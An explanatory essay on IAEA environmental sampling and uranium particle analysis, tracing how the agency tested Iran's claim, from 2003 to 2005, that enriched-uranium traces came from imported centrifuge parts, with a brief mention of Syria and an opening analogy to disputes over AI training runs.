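# Uranium Contamination Claims in Iran and Syria and Their Lessons for Disputes over the Origins of AI Models

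## What can uranium particles show, and what is a contamination defence?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether states use their nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. One of its methods is environmental sampling, in which inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloth, or collect soil, water or plants, and laboratories search the samples for traces of uranium and plutonium. Sometimes the traces point to material that the state never reported. The state may then reply that the uranium came from an outside source and reached the site by accident. This is a contamination defence, and Iran and Syria both offered one in the 2000s. An AI developer accused of hiding a very large training run could similarly say that its model learned its abilities from the outputs of another company's model.

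### What a state has to declare

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to let the IAEA verify this. Each state signs a safeguards agreement based on the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). The state accepts checks on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities, keeps accounts of that material and reports it to the IAEA. The reported material is its declared inventory. The checks do not cover uranium still in mining or ore processing, and the full procedures start once the uranium is pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich.

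A state cannot narrow the IAEA's remit by leaving material out of its declaration. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022), the safeguards agreement applies to all the material that the rules cover, declared or not. Inspectors therefore have to check whether a declaration is complete as well as correct.

The inspectors take their own measurements at the sites. The Director General, who heads the IAEA's staff, reports the findings to the Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, which decides how to respond. The Board can call on a state to take an urgent step without waiting for a legal dispute to end. It can also conclude that the IAEA cannot verify that no nuclear material has been diverted to weapons, and may then report the state to the UN Security Council. A tutorial by NTI, a US non-profit organisation, lists Iraq, North Korea and Libya among the states the Board has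 reported.

The Board can act without proof of a weapons programme if the IAEA cannot verify that material has stayed in peaceful use. The 1972 template obliges the Board to give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it, and a contamination defence is one way for the state to do so. The defence helps only if the IAEA can check it, because otherwise the agency still cannot verify peaceful use.

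### Kinds of uranium

Uranium has several isotopes, which behave almost alike chemically but differ in mass. Natural uranium is about 99.3% U-238 and 0.7% U-235, with a minute amount of U-234. U-235 is the isotope that fissions readily, so reactor operators and weapon makers enrich uranium to raise its share of U-235. Enrichment leaves behind depleted uranium, which contains less U-235 than natural uranium. Low enriched uranium (LEU) contains more U-235 than natural uranium but less than 20%, and most power reactors that use it need less than 5%. Highly enriched uranium (HEU) contains 20% or more, and the IAEA classes it as suitable for direct use in a weapon.

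A grain with 60% U-235 is fairly strong evidence that someone, somewhere, enriched uranium to at least that level. Natural uranium is harder to interpret because it has the same mix of isotopes in a rock as in a fuel rod made from unenriched metal. For such grains, the IAEA asks whether the uranium is anthropogenic, meaning that people have processed it chemically.

U-236 forms when U-235 captures a slow neutron (Simons and Fassett, 2017, *Measurement of uranium-236 in particles by secondary ion mass spectrometry*). In ore this happens so rarely that U-236 makes up roughly one part in ten billion, far below what the usual instruments can detect. A measurable share means that the uranium has received a heavy dose of neutrons, usually in a reactor. If enriched uranium contains that much U-236, someone probably recovered uranium from spent reactor fuel and fed it into an enrichment plant. The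 IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2004) interprets raised U-236 in LEU and HEU particles as a sign of such recycled feed. An enrichment programme that has used only freshly mined uranium could not have produced these particles, so U-236 can narrow the list of possible origins.

### From cloth to measurement

Sampling works because every nuclear process, however well contained, releases a little of its material, a fact that *Incorporation of New, Automated Environmental Sampling Systems into Safeguards Approaches* (Boyer, Anheier and colleagues, 2013) takes as its starting point. Some of the material settles on equipment and walls, and some drifts out to soil, plants and streams. Cleaning rarely removes all of it.

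IAEA staff pack each swipe kit in a clean room. The IAEA's *Swipe Check* lists two pairs of latex gloves, six to ten cotton cloths and a supply of bags. At the site, two inspectors swipe their own hands and clothing before going in, so that the laboratory can later tell whether they brought uranium with them. One inspector then wipes the chosen surfaces, using several cloths on each spot, while the other handles the bags and avoids touching the cloths. The sealed samples go to the IAEA's laboratory at Seibersdorf, near Vienna.

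Staff there first measure the radiation coming through the closed bag. They then replace the names of the country and site with a code and divide the samples among partner laboratories. The IAEA's *How Environmental Sampling Helps Verify the Peaceful Use of Nuclear* counts 24 of these laboratories in 11 countries. The IAEA also slips blank cloths and cloths with a known amount of material in among the real samples. It uses them to check whether a laboratory is contaminating samples, which would lead it to find uranium on the blanks, and whether its methods are sensitive enough to detect the known amounts.

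The laboratories can then analyse the cloth in two ways, and often use both. In bulk analysis, a chemist dissolves the whole cloth and measures the amount and average isotopic make-up of the uranium and plutonium it held. This is very sensitive, but averages can mislead. Suppose a cloth carries 99 grains of natural uranium and one equally heavy grain with 60% U-235. The average is about 1.3% U-235, which looks like slightly enriched uranium, though there may never have been any at the site. Particle analysis avoids this problem by measuring the grains one at a time.

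Analysts first have to find the particles. David Donohue, then head of the IAEA's clean laboratory, describes the search in the IAEA Bulletin's *Key Tools for Nuclear Inspections* (2002). The analyst presses a sticky carbon disc onto the cloth to lift off the dust, then puts the disc in an electron microscope. Heavy elements scatter back more electrons than light ones, so grains of uranium or plutonium stand out. A computer logs these grains, taking four to six hours to cover a few square millimetres. X-rays from each grain then show which elements it contains. Analysts can also lay the dust against a detector and expose it to neutrons. Grains that contain fissile isotopes such as U-235 undergo fission and leave tracks that show where they are.

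The microscope cannot distinguish isotopes, so many laboratories use secondary ion mass spectrometry. A beam of ions knocks charged atoms off the grain, and the instrument sorts and counts them by mass. The analyst divides the count at mass 235 by the count at mass 238 and uses the ratio to calculate that grain's enrichment. An automated run can cover several thousand uranium particles. In 2010 the IAEA received a larger, more precise version of the instrument. Poths, Sangely and Siegmund (2014) report in *Application of LG-SIMS to Uranium Particles Analysis for IAEA Safeguards* that it made rare signatures easier to find.

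U-236 takes more care, because a U-235 atom that has picked up a hydrogen atom weighs almost exactly the same. The two masses differ by one part in 38,000, too little to separate in practice on so small a grain. Analysts estimate the unwanted signal from U-238, which picks up hydrogen at the same rate and then appears at mass 239, and subtract it:

U-236 / U-235 = (count at mass 236 / count at mass 235) − (count at mass 239 / count at mass 238)

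The correction makes the measurement less precise, especially at higher enrichment. For a particle of one picogram (a trillionth of a gram), calculations that Simons and Fassett reproduce put the smallest detectable share of U-236 below 0.0002% in natural uranium but at about 0.005% in uranium enriched to 90%. HEU made from recycled fuel typically contains more than 0.1% U-236, some twenty times that limit. Detecting substantial U-236 in a grain of HEU is therefore strong evidence that it is present, while failing to find any is weaker evidence that it is absent, since a small amount could fall below the limit, particularly in the smallest grains.

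A uranium particle's size, shape, surface, chemical compound and impurities depend on how the uranium was processed and what happened to it afterwards. These features can help distinguish particles that have the same isotopic composition but come from different processes, which matters most for natural uranium. In plutonium, the build-up of americium-241 also indicates when the material was last purified, because purification removes the americium.

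Finally, analysts compare the results with the state's declaration. If the two disagree, they can have the laboratory recheck its figures, test archived cloths or ask inspectors for new samples. Boyer and colleagues describe a delay of many months between sampling and result, and each new round of questions can add another delay.

### A particle outside the declared inventory

These traces have negligible mass. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of material from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. For HEU, that is 25 kg of U-235, and it would take more than 25 quadrillion one-picogram particles to reach it. Syria even argued that the particles found on its territory were not undeclared nuclear material at all.

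The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2009) says that uranium particles of a type not in the declared inventory raise questions about whether the declaration is correct and complete, and that the IAEA has a duty to pursue those questions. That seems right, because a particle comes from some larger amount of uranium. If nothing in the declared inventory could have shed it, the larger amount is or was somewhere else, possibly in another country. In either case, the declaration does not account for the particle, so another explanation is needed.

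In 1991, this reasoning helped uncover an undeclared enrichment programme in Iraq. Inspectors swiped dust from equipment, and analysts found uranium whose isotopes matched no known declared material. Donohue writes that some of it was so depleted that it could only have come from electromagnetic separation, an enrichment method that no country was known to still use. After further inspections and analyses, Iraq disclosed the programme.

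However, particles that do match the declared inventory cannot rule out undeclared material, because a hidden batch of the same grade would leave identical particles.

### What makes a contamination defence testable

Analysts can learn a good deal from a particle's composition about how the uranium was made, but much less about how the particle reached the place where it was found. Composition does not identify the maker, because two plants with similar feed and equipment can produce similar material. It also does not show when the particle arrived. Where analysts can measure an age, it is the time since the uranium was last purified, which may have happened years earlier and on another continent. Second-hand machinery, air and people can also carry uranium dust from one place to another. *The New Nuclear Forensics* (Fedchenko 2015) includes a section on uranium particles on the clothing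 of hostages in Iraq.

The same set of particles can therefore have several possible explanations. In 2004 the IAEA was still considering four for the enriched particles in Iran, and the isotopes alone could not show which was correct. The particles could have come from contamination on the imported parts Iran had pointed to, contamination on equipment whose suppliers the agency did not know about, undeclared uranium imports, or undeclared enrichment inside the country.

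A contamination defence is the claim that a suspicious trace came from an outside source and not from the forbidden or undeclared activity it seems to show. Laboratories use "cross-contamination" for a different problem, in which the sampling team, the kit or the laboratory contaminates the sample. The check swipes and blank cloths guard against cross-contamination, but they don't help if the uranium was already on the surface when the inspectors arrived.

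The claim that uranium dust came from elsewhere is, by itself, too vague for any sample to count against it. To be testable, it must name a source, a route and a date. The source must be a particular supplier, stock or object that inspectors could sample themselves and compare with the dust. The route determines which surfaces the uranium could have touched. Inspectors can check the date against shipping papers, the age of buildings and the age of the uranium, since particles cannot have arrived before they were made.

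A contamination defence should predict which types of particle will be found, where they will be found, and where there will be none. Checking this prediction is the best way to expose a false story. If the state blames a shipment of dirty machine parts, but the dust is thickest in a room where no such part ever stood, its story is doubtful. A prediction made before the state has seen the laboratory results deserves more credit, because a state that has seen them can choose a source to fit. How much more credit it deserves depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the finding if the contamination story is true divided by its probability if the rival story is true.

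Iran told the IAEA that the particles of low-enriched and highly enriched uranium had come in on imported components for gas centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. It said that it had never enriched uranium beyond 1.2% U-235 in its own centrifuge work, and that any particles above that level must therefore have come from abroad.

Syria's case concerned particles of anthropogenic natural uranium from Dair Alzour, where Israel destroyed a building in September 2007. According to information given to the IAEA, the building was a nuclear reactor. Syria said that it was a non-nuclear military installation and that the uranium came from the missiles that destroyed it.

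## Why did the IAEA at first doubt Iran's explanation?

In August 2003 Iran blamed the uranium particles on imported centrifuge parts, but it had earlier told the IAEA that its enrichment programme was homegrown. Over the next few months it changed other details of its account, usually after inspectors had found evidence that did not fit it. The pattern of contamination also raised doubts. If all the particles had come in on the same parts, inspectors should have found similar mixtures of particles wherever the parts had been, but they did not.

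### A programme said to have used no uranium

In August 2002 the media reported that Iran was building a large underground nuclear facility at Natanz. The IAEA's Director General went there in February 2003, and Iran declared two enrichment plants: a pilot plant for about 1,000 centrifuges and a commercial plant for more than 50,000. A gas centrifuge is a fast-spinning cylinder filled with uranium hexafluoride (UF6), a compound that becomes a gas when warmed. The heavier U-238 collects near the wall, which leaves the gas near the centre slightly richer in U-235. Each centrifuge enriches the gas by only a small amount, so a plant passes it through many of them in turn.

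Iranian officials said they had never tested a centrifuge with nuclear material, even though over 100 centrifuge casings already stood in the pilot plant. According to the IAEA's June 2003 report, they described about five years of modelling and simulation, including tests of the spinning rotors with and without inert gas. They also said that the programme was indigenous and that its designers had worked from scientific publications and patents.

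IAEA centrifuge experts visited that month and did not believe Iran's explanation. They recognised the Natanz machines as an early European design. The IAEA reported in August that they also judged that nobody could have reached that level using only open sources and simulation, without running UF6 through a machine.

Meanwhile, inspectors were taking baseline samples in the pilot plant. These are swipes taken before any uranium enters a plant, for comparison with later samples. Iran first fed UF6 into a centrifuge there on 25 June 2003. Two weeks earlier, the IAEA had told Iran that swipes from the plant's chemical traps, which catch stray UF6, contained HEU particles. Further samples contained natural uranium, LEU and other types of HEU, and the dust differed between centrifuge casings. A diplomat quoted in Dawn's *HEU traces found in Iran* (2004) put the highest enrichment at 80%.

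### Imported parts enter the account

At a meeting in August 2003, Iranian officials told the IAEA that they had investigated extensively and that the HEU must have come in on imported centrifuge parts. The parts were for the P-1, as the IAEA called the early European centrifuge design used at Natanz. According to the broadcaster RFE/RL (2003), Ali-Akbar Salehi, Iran's representative to the agency, said publicly that the equipment had been contaminated before Iran bought it.

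Iran's explanation could be true only if the programme was not indigenous, and at the same meeting Iran withdrew its claim that it was. Iran now said that it had decided in 1985 to enrich uranium, had received centrifuge drawings through a foreign intermediary around 1987, and had bought about 2,000 components and some subassemblies abroad. It still denied having put UF6 into any machine before the tests at Natanz. The Arms Control Association, a US policy group, pointed out that Iran also withdrew its earlier statement about inert gas.

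That denial lasted until October. In a letter dated 21 October 2003, Iran acknowledged that it had tested centrifuges with UF6 at the workshop of the Kalaye Electric Company in Tehran. The IAEA reports from 2003 make it possible to set the versions side by side:

| | February to June 2003 | August 2003 | October and November 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the programme | 1997 | 1985 | 1985 |
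| Foreign supply | None, open sources only | Drawings and about 2,000 components | The same, with a list of the imported items |
| Tests with inert gas | Some | None | Xenon, in 1998 |
| Tests with UF6 before Natanz | None | None | 1999 to 2002, reaching 1.2% U-235 |
| The missing 1.9 kg of UF6 | Leaked through valves | Leaked, and perhaps evaporated in the heat | Used in the tests |

Not all of the changes weakened the contamination defence. The experts had recognised a European design before Iran admitted having foreign drawings and parts, so the IAEA did not have to rely on Iran's word that it had bought technology abroad. But Iran made the admission only after it had seen the HEU results and needed a foreign source to explain them. The October letter did more damage, because it asked the IAEA to believe that Iran had never enriched uranium beyond 1.2% with centrifuges, when Iran had until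 then denied enriching any.

Evidence had also contradicted other Iranian denials. Iran had said it had never made UF4, a compound used to make UF6. In July 2003 laboratory results showed depleted UF4 in waste from a Tehran laboratory, and in August Iran acknowledged that it had made UF4 in experiments, using uranium it had earlier recorded as lost in processing.

The IAEA was nevertheless willing to accept contamination as an explanation. That same summer it asked about particles of depleted uranium, also missing from the declared inventory, at two other nuclear facilities in Tehran. Iran suggested that some had come from shielded containers and named the countries that had sent them. The IAEA compared its results with environmental samples it already had from those countries and concluded within weeks that the containers could have been the source. For the centrifuge parts, Iran identified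 the batches it blamed and some of the intermediaries, but maintained that it did not know where the parts had come from. The IAEA therefore had to find the source itself before it could make a similar comparison.

### Access to Kalaye Electric

Kalaye was the obvious place to look for evidence of earlier centrifuge tests. Iran told the IAEA that the site was a watch factory which also made a few centrifuge components, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Kalaye Electric* (2005). In February 2003 the IAEA asked to visit and take swipe samples. Iran declined, arguing that it would be obliged to allow this only if it had an Additional Protocol in force. Iran had not yet signed this further agreement, which gives inspectors wider access.

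Iran then allowed access in stages. In March inspectors saw part of the site, but Iranian officials kept them out of one building, saying it was used for storage and no keys were available. In May inspectors saw the whole workshop but could not take samples. Iran refused sampling again in July but allowed it between 9 and 12 August.

By then, walls at the premises had been removed and large areas repainted, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Iran Failed to Disclose Its Atomic Steps, Agency Says*. Iran said that it was turning a storage facility into a laboratory. The IAEA warned that the work might affect the accuracy of the samples. In November 2004, it listed the renovation among the steps Iran had taken to conceal its enrichment programme, and said the purpose was to prevent inspectors from detecting the use of nuclear material.

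The August swipes still picked up particles of HEU and LEU that did not match Iran's declared inventory. But the renovation made the findings harder to interpret, because builders can remove dust from one room and carry it into another. A type of particle missing from Kalaye might once have been there.

Iran also hid the centrifuges from Kalaye. In early October 2003 it told inspectors that it had scrapped them all, but they were in storage at Pars Trash, another company in Tehran. Iran presented them at Natanz at the end of the month. Inspectors needed swipes from these machines to find out whether imported parts carried HEU, so Iran had been withholding evidence that might have supported its own explanation.

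The concealment is weak evidence that Iran secretly produced HEU. Iran had run unreported UF6 tests at Kalaye and had reason to hide them, so the renovation and the hidden machines would have been likely even if every particle of HEU had come from abroad. They did, however, show that the IAEA could not rely on statements it could not check.

### The missing uranium hexafluoride

The UF6 for the Kalaye tests came from about a tonne of natural UF6 that Iran had imported in 1991, in one large cylinder and two small ones, without reporting it. In March 2003 inspectors noticed that one of the small cylinders was lighter than Iran had declared. Iran replied that 1.9 kg had escaped through leaking valves on the two small cylinders, and in April it added that the leaks had been discovered only a year before. In August it also cited the heat, saying the storage area reached 55 °C in summer.

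A UF6 leak should have left traces where the cylinders had stood, under the roof of the Tehran Research Reactor building. At the request of Iran's atomic energy organisation, inspectors took samples there, and the laboratories found UF6. IAEA experts still did not consider the leak technically credible. In October Iran confirmed that the 1.9 kg had gone into centrifuges at Kalaye and that the authorities had blamed leaking valves to conceal this.

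The 1.9 kg of natural UF6 contained only about 9 grams of U-235, compared with 25 kg in a significant quantity of HEU. The admission mattered mainly because it confirmed the experts' view that Iran must have tested its machines with uranium.

It also left the traces under the roof unexplained. In February 2004 Iran said that the particles had most probably come from a second leak, from bottles of UF6 from its own laboratory experiments that had been in the building in 1997 and 1998. Iran stood by this explanation in May and promised to supply the date and circumstances of the leak. The IAEA reported in June that its experts did not find this credible either, "for a number of technical reasons" that it did not list. In July Iran sent new details about the uranium from which it had made the UF6. In September the IAEA still considered a leaking bottle technically implausible, and said that it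 could pursue the matter only if new information appeared.

The first leak story was false, even though the swipes had confirmed its main prediction. If the cylinders had leaked, one would expect uranium under the roof, but it could evidently get there in some other way. The centrifuge parts posed the same problem. HEU on an imported part was consistent with Iran's explanation, but the part could also have picked up the HEU after it reached Iran. To distinguish these possibilities, the IAEA had to look at how the different types of particle were distributed.

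### Three mismatches

In October 2003, inspectors took swipe samples from all the major imported and Iranian-made components and from manufacturing equipment. The results were not consistent with a single imported source. The IAEA listed three discrepancies in February 2004 and repeated them in more detail in June.

The IAEA's first reason for doubt was that imported components carried both LEU and HEU, while components made in Iran carried mostly LEU. Iran said that its own components had picked up all their uranium from the imported ones. If so, both should have carried roughly the same mixture.

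An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that three in ten particles on the imported parts were HEU, and that an Iranian part picked up 20 particles from them at random. The chance that at most one of the 20 would be HEU is

0.7²⁰ + 20 × 0.3 × 0.7¹⁹ ≈ 0.008,

or less than 1%. The real figure would be higher, because dust does not move at random. An Iranian part may have touched only one imported part, and that part may have carried little HEU. But if such chance contacts were the reason, some Iranian parts should have had a lot of HEU, and the IAEA reported a general difference between the two groups. An additional source of LEU inside Iran would also explain the difference. Iran's own tests were one such source, though by its account only for uranium of up to 1.2%.

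The second discrepancy was that the types of particle at the Natanz pilot plant differed from those at Kalaye and at Farayand Technique, a Kalaye subsidiary near Esfahan that checked the quality of centrifuge components. Iran blamed imported P-1 parts for the contamination at all three sites. A diplomat quoted in Dawn's *Iran not cleared yet* (2004) argued that if Iran had no undeclared work to hide, the contamination should have been uniform across the sites.

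The difference in contamination between Natanz and Kalaye did not prove that Iran had secretly enriched uranium. Iran had received sample components in 1987 and parts for 500 centrifuges between 1994 and 1996, and different consignments could have carried different dust. If one consignment had gone mainly to Natanz and another to Kalaye, the sites would have differed without any secret enrichment. To check this, the IAEA needed to know where each part had been. It had asked for this information in August 2003, and in May 2004 Iran described how the parts had moved within the country. The movements were so complicated that IAEA experts did not expect the description to help unless they also learned where the parts had come from.

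The third discrepancy was the most serious for Iran. Particles with 36% U-235 came almost entirely from one room at Kalaye and from a balancing machine that had been moved from Kalaye to Farayand. Engineers use such machines to make sure that rotors spin without wobbling. Both the room and the machine seemed to have held more than trace quantities of this uranium, while the imported centrifuge parts had only negligible traces.

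The IAEA illustrated this with a graph of the particles' U-235 against their U-236. Plotting both isotopes helps to separate sources, because centrifuges concentrate U-236 along with U-235, though less strongly. Particles from one plant with one kind of feed should therefore lie along a single rising curve, from the feed to the most enriched product. The graph shows a large, dense group of points around 36% U-235, which looks more like a batch of finished material than like dust from all the stages of a plant.

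Almost no particles of 36% uranium had turned up on the imported parts, so the IAEA inferred that this uranium had reached the room and the machine in some other way. The argument is strong, because lightly contaminated parts could hardly have made a room and a machine much dirtier than themselves, unless the dirty parts had since been cleaned or removed. Iran also said in May 2004 that the machine had stood at Natanz from February to November 2003, yet almost all the 36% particles were found elsewhere. If such a heavily contaminated machine left so few particles at Natanz in nine months, it is even less likely that nearly clean parts caused the heavy contamination.

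None of this showed that Iran had made the 36% uranium. The IAEA noted that this level is characteristic of material for certain research reactors outside Iran. An unreported import of such material, or contaminated equipment from another supplier, would have explained the cluster at least as well as secret enrichment. The finding counted against the route Iran had named, but the uranium might still have come by an innocent one.

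### The supplier state's objection

By early 2004 the IAEA believed it knew which state most of the centrifuge parts had come from, though its reports did not name the state. The IAEA and the state compared their laboratory results. The state then told the IAEA that its territory could not plausibly be the source of all the contamination in Iran, partly because the particles found there had a significantly higher share of U-236 than its own material.

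This is a reasonable objection, because a plant whose material contains little U-236 is unlikely to have shed particles that contain much more. But the results came from the state itself, which would have less to answer for if it could disown some of the HEU. In February the IAEA had said that it was indispensable to take its own samples where the parts came from. By June the state had still not allowed this, and the two sides were discussing how the agency could independently authenticate the state's results.

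The objection also gives only limited support to the case against Iran. The UF6 that Iran admitted putting into its centrifuges at Kalaye was natural uranium, which could not have yielded particles rich in U-236. To make them, Iran would have needed a supply of uranium recycled from reactor fuel that the IAEA did not know about. The high U-236 therefore counted against both the idea that everything came from one supplier and the idea that Iran had secretly enriched the uranium it was known to have. It suggested a further source, and the IAEA began consulting another state. The IAEA also said that, with the information it then had, it was unlikely to be able to trace the 36% uranium to parts from the first state.

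### Iran's published replies

Iran answered the February findings in *Communication of 5 March 2004 from the Permanent Mission* (2004), which the IAEA circulated. Citing a third country's investigations, Iran said that the centrifuge parts sold to it had been used before. It said this shed light on the contamination, though it could not give a conclusive account itself. Previous use would explain how a part could arrive with enriched uranium on it, but not why Iranian parts carried a different mixture or why one room had so much 36% uranium. The IAEA's staff replied in *Secretariat response to Comments and Explanatory notes provided by Iran in INFCIRC/628* (2004) that Iran had not answered the questions and that the issue remained open.

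Iran gave a more substantial answer to the June findings in *Communication of 13 June 2004 from the Permanent Mission* (2004), which the IAEA published. Iran argued that the agency had drawn conclusions too early, from too few samples, and that the agency's doubts had shrunk as samples accumulated. Iran's best example was a group of HEU particles with 54% U-235. It said the IAEA had told it on 15 May that the latest results generally supported the view that these particles came from the imported parts.

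Iran expected the imported parts to explain the 36% particles too. It said that the IAEA had found these particles in only one room as of October 2003, but was now reporting them at other locations and on imported parts. This was true but proved little, because the main new location was a machine that had come from Kalaye, and the amounts on the imported parts were negligible. Still, Iran had made a testable prediction that more swipes from the imported parts would show they were the source.

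In June 2004 the IAEA described the origin of the contamination as one of the two most important issues for understanding Iran's enrichment programme. That September it began to move towards Iran's explanation for most of the HEU, but it still lacked its own samples from the places where the parts had been made and stored.

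## What led the IAEA to accept Iran's explanation for most of the highly enriched uranium?

The most important evidence came from centrifuge parts that Pakistan supplied in 2005. The IAEA's laboratory analysed swipe samples from them, and the results supported Iran's statement that most of the highly enriched uranium (HEU) had come from abroad. The agency had been moving towards this view since September 2004, because the HEU in Iran resembled the HEU on the imported parts. It did not reach the same conclusion about the low-enriched uranium, and the foreign origin of the HEU did not excuse Iran's hidden uranium work.

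### The change of September 2004

In June 2004 the IAEA stressed the differences in contamination between sites and between parts. Three months later it reported that most of the highly enriched uranium (HEU) at Kalaye and Natanz correlated reasonably well with the HEU on imported parts. Its analysts had also modelled the enrichment process in a possible country of origin. Such a model uses a plant's feed and the arrangement of its centrifuges to predict the isotopes at each stage. If the particles found in Iran have those isotopes, the plant could have produced them.

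The agency now found it plausible that the HEU at the two sites "may not have resulted from enrichment of uranium by Iran at those locations". This finding did not rule out enrichment elsewhere in Iran or cover the LEU.

Iran's best evidence was a group of particles with about 54% U-235, which also contained U-236. Inspectors found them on the surfaces of imported parts, as expected if Iran's explanation was correct. In April 2004 inspectors visited two places in Tehran where Iran said it had tested rotors mechanically, and they found HEU on those rotors too. By November they had found many 54% particles on rotors assembled from imported parts.

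### Seven observations from about 300 samples

By November 2004 inspectors had taken about 300 samples at places where Iran had made, processed or stored centrifuge parts. The IAEA drew seven main observations from them but did not state which explanation each one supported. The right-hand column gives the most natural reading of each.

| Observation | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|
| Iranian-made parts carried mostly LEU, while imported parts carried LEU and HEU | An additional source of LEU, possibly in Iran |
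| Contamination at the Natanz pilot plant differed from that at Kalaye and Farayand | More than one source, or different consignments |
| Imported parts, Kalaye and its balancing machines had particles of up to about 70% U-235 but practically no depleted uranium | Enrichment outside Iran |
| Many samples had LEU and HEU with raised U-236, as did some from a possible country of origin, though at a different level | Enrichment outside Iran, probably in more than one place |
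| Particles of about 36% U-235 came mainly from one room at Kalaye and from the balancing machines | A source other than the P-1 parts |
| Many particles of about 54% U-235 were on imported parts and on rotors built from them, with some at Kalaye | Contamination from imported parts |
| Some 54% particles were in the chemical traps of the Natanz pilot plant before it had started up | Something other than enrichment at that plant |

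Three of these were the discrepancies that had made the IAEA doubt Iran earlier in the year, though a second foreign source could explain them at least as well as secret HEU production could.

The near absence of depleted uranium helped Iran's case more. Making one kilogram of 54% uranium from natural uranium leaves about 130 kg of depleted uranium, if the waste still contains 0.3% U-235. A secret plant that started from natural uranium should therefore have left depleted particles somewhere. Used parts from a foreign plant might not carry any, because centrifuges at the high-enrichment end receive uranium that other machines have already enriched, and even their waste contains more U-235 than natural uranium does.

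This argument has two weaknesses. First, if Iran had secretly imported LEU and enriched it further, that would not have left depleted uranium either. Second, Iran had produced a little depleted uranium at Kalaye in the tests it admitted to, yet barely any of it turned up in the samples. The quantities were small and Iran had since renovated the site, but the example shows that swipe samples can miss depleted uranium that is present at a site.

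The particles in the chemical traps are harder to interpret. The pilot plant could not have made them, since Iran had not yet put any uranium into it. Vacuum pumps might have drawn dust off the imported parts and into the traps, but that is only a guess. In September 2004 the IAEA said it needed more work to understand how the particles got there.

### How Iranian parts could have picked up uranium

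If the imported parts were the source, the IAEA still had to explain how enriched uranium had reached parts made in Iran. In November 2004 it suggested that the Iranian parts, even if they were made in fairly clean conditions and never used for enrichment, could have been contaminated by quality-control equipment that was also used to check the imported parts. For example, an imported part could leave dust on a measuring bench, and the next Iranian part placed there could pick it up.

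Contamination from shared equipment would explain how a part that had never touched uranium gas could carry enriched uranium. It explains less well why the Iranian parts carried mostly LEU, because equipment that had handled the imported parts should have passed on HEU as well. If the shared equipment was the balancing machines, which carried a lot of 36% uranium, one would expect the Iranian parts to carry it too. The explanation is more plausible if the shared equipment had mostly handled imported parts with LEU on them, or if some of the LEU came from elsewhere. The IAEA presented this explanation only as a possibility.

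In November, the agency judged that its data tended, on balance, to support Iran's explanation for "much" of the contamination. It continued to investigate other possible sources, including undeclared enrichment in Iran, undeclared uranium imports, and contaminated equipment from unknown suppliers. If the uranium came from unknown suppliers' equipment, Iran would not have made it but would have left purchases out of its account. The IAEA wanted to examine the particles' chemical and physical composition and take samples where the parts had come from before reaching a firm conclusion.

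### Samples from the supply route

Iran had told the agency that the parts were stored in another country in the mid-1990s before they were shipped to Iran. By November 2004, inspectors had visited three locations in the other country and sampled the warehouses and some of the equipment inside. They went back in January 2005 and collected more samples at one location in March.

In November 2005, the IAEA reported that the samples from a storage location had shown no traces of nuclear material. The UN Secretary-General later forwarded this report to the Security Council with others on Iran, in *Letter dated 6 February 2006 from the Secretary-General* (Annan, 2006). The negative result is only weak evidence against Iran's account. Parts that contaminated several sites in Iran could be expected to have left some dust in storage too, but about ten years had passed, and the parts may have stayed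 in their packaging.

The IAEA had also asked to take samples from centrifuges and parts in the state that had supplied most of Iran's P-1 components. On 21 May 2005 it received centrifuge parts from a member state. In the IAEA's *Statement of the DDG-SG In the June 2005 Board of Governors' Meeting* (2005), the agency's head of safeguards told the Board that analyzing the swipe samples would take about two months. The laboratory finished in early August.

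The IAEA did not name the state, but *No Proof Found of Iran Arms Program* (Linzer, 2005) reported that it was Pakistan. The equipment included discarded centrifuge parts that matched those sold to Iran by Abdul Qadeer Khan, a leading Pakistani nuclear scientist who ran a smuggling network. Pakistan had refused to let inspectors question Khan or visit its nuclear facilities.

The IAEA could analyse the parts itself, but it depended on Pakistan to provide them. It could not be sure that the dust on them was representative of the dust on the parts Iran had bought a decade earlier. The parts Pakistan provided did support Iran's explanation, and this is more convincing because Pakistan had little reason to want a match. It had earlier argued that it could not be the source of all the contamination, and a state that wanted to disown the HEU could have handed over clean parts.

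Iran also could not have adapted its explanation to these results, because it had blamed foreign parts in August 2003, almost two years before the IAEA could test the parts from Pakistan. If Iran had secretly made the HEU itself, it would have needed a similar enrichment process, and probably recycled uranium as feed, to produce particles that resembled Pakistan's. That is possible but unlikely.

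According to Linzer, scientists from the United States, France, Japan, Britain and Russia spent nine months secretly studying the inspectors' data. Officials told her that the IAEA had brought the scientists together partly to keep the White House from challenging the findings, as it had challenged the agency's findings on Iraq before the 2003 invasion.

### The verdict of September 2005

On 2 September 2005 the IAEA reported that the sample results "on balance" favoured Iran's claim that "most" of the HEU particles had come from abroad. The agency said it could not yet settle where all the contamination had come from, particularly the LEU.

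"On balance" means that the evidence as a whole favoured Iran's explanation, even though the IAEA had not explained every discrepancy. By saying "most", the agency allowed that some HEU might have come from another source. This conclusion was stronger than the agency's statement of November 2004, but it covered only the HEU. The earlier statement had said that "much" of the contamination probably came from abroad, without distinguishing LEU from HEU.

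The IAEA's report was more cautious than earlier press coverage. Linzer wrote in August that the scientists had "definitively matched" the HEU to the Pakistani equipment, and a Western diplomat told her that the IAEA would describe the contamination issue as resolved. The IAEA's report also gave no isotope measurements for the Pakistani parts, so outsiders could not judge how close the match was.

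### The unresolved LEU

The origin of the LEU was harder to establish because Iran's own centrifuge programme might have produced it. Iran admitted to enriching uranium to 1.2% U-235, so a particle with 4% might have come from Pakistan or from an undisclosed test in Tehran. Raised U-236 would suggest that a particle did not come from Iran's known feed, but an LEU particle without measurable U-236 could have come from either country.

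In July 2004 inspectors recovered about 650 g of uranium from the dismantled Kalaye equipment and sent it for analysis. The analysis could help check what Iran had done with the uranium from its admitted tests, but it could not show whether Iran had carried out other tests with uranium the IAEA did not know about.

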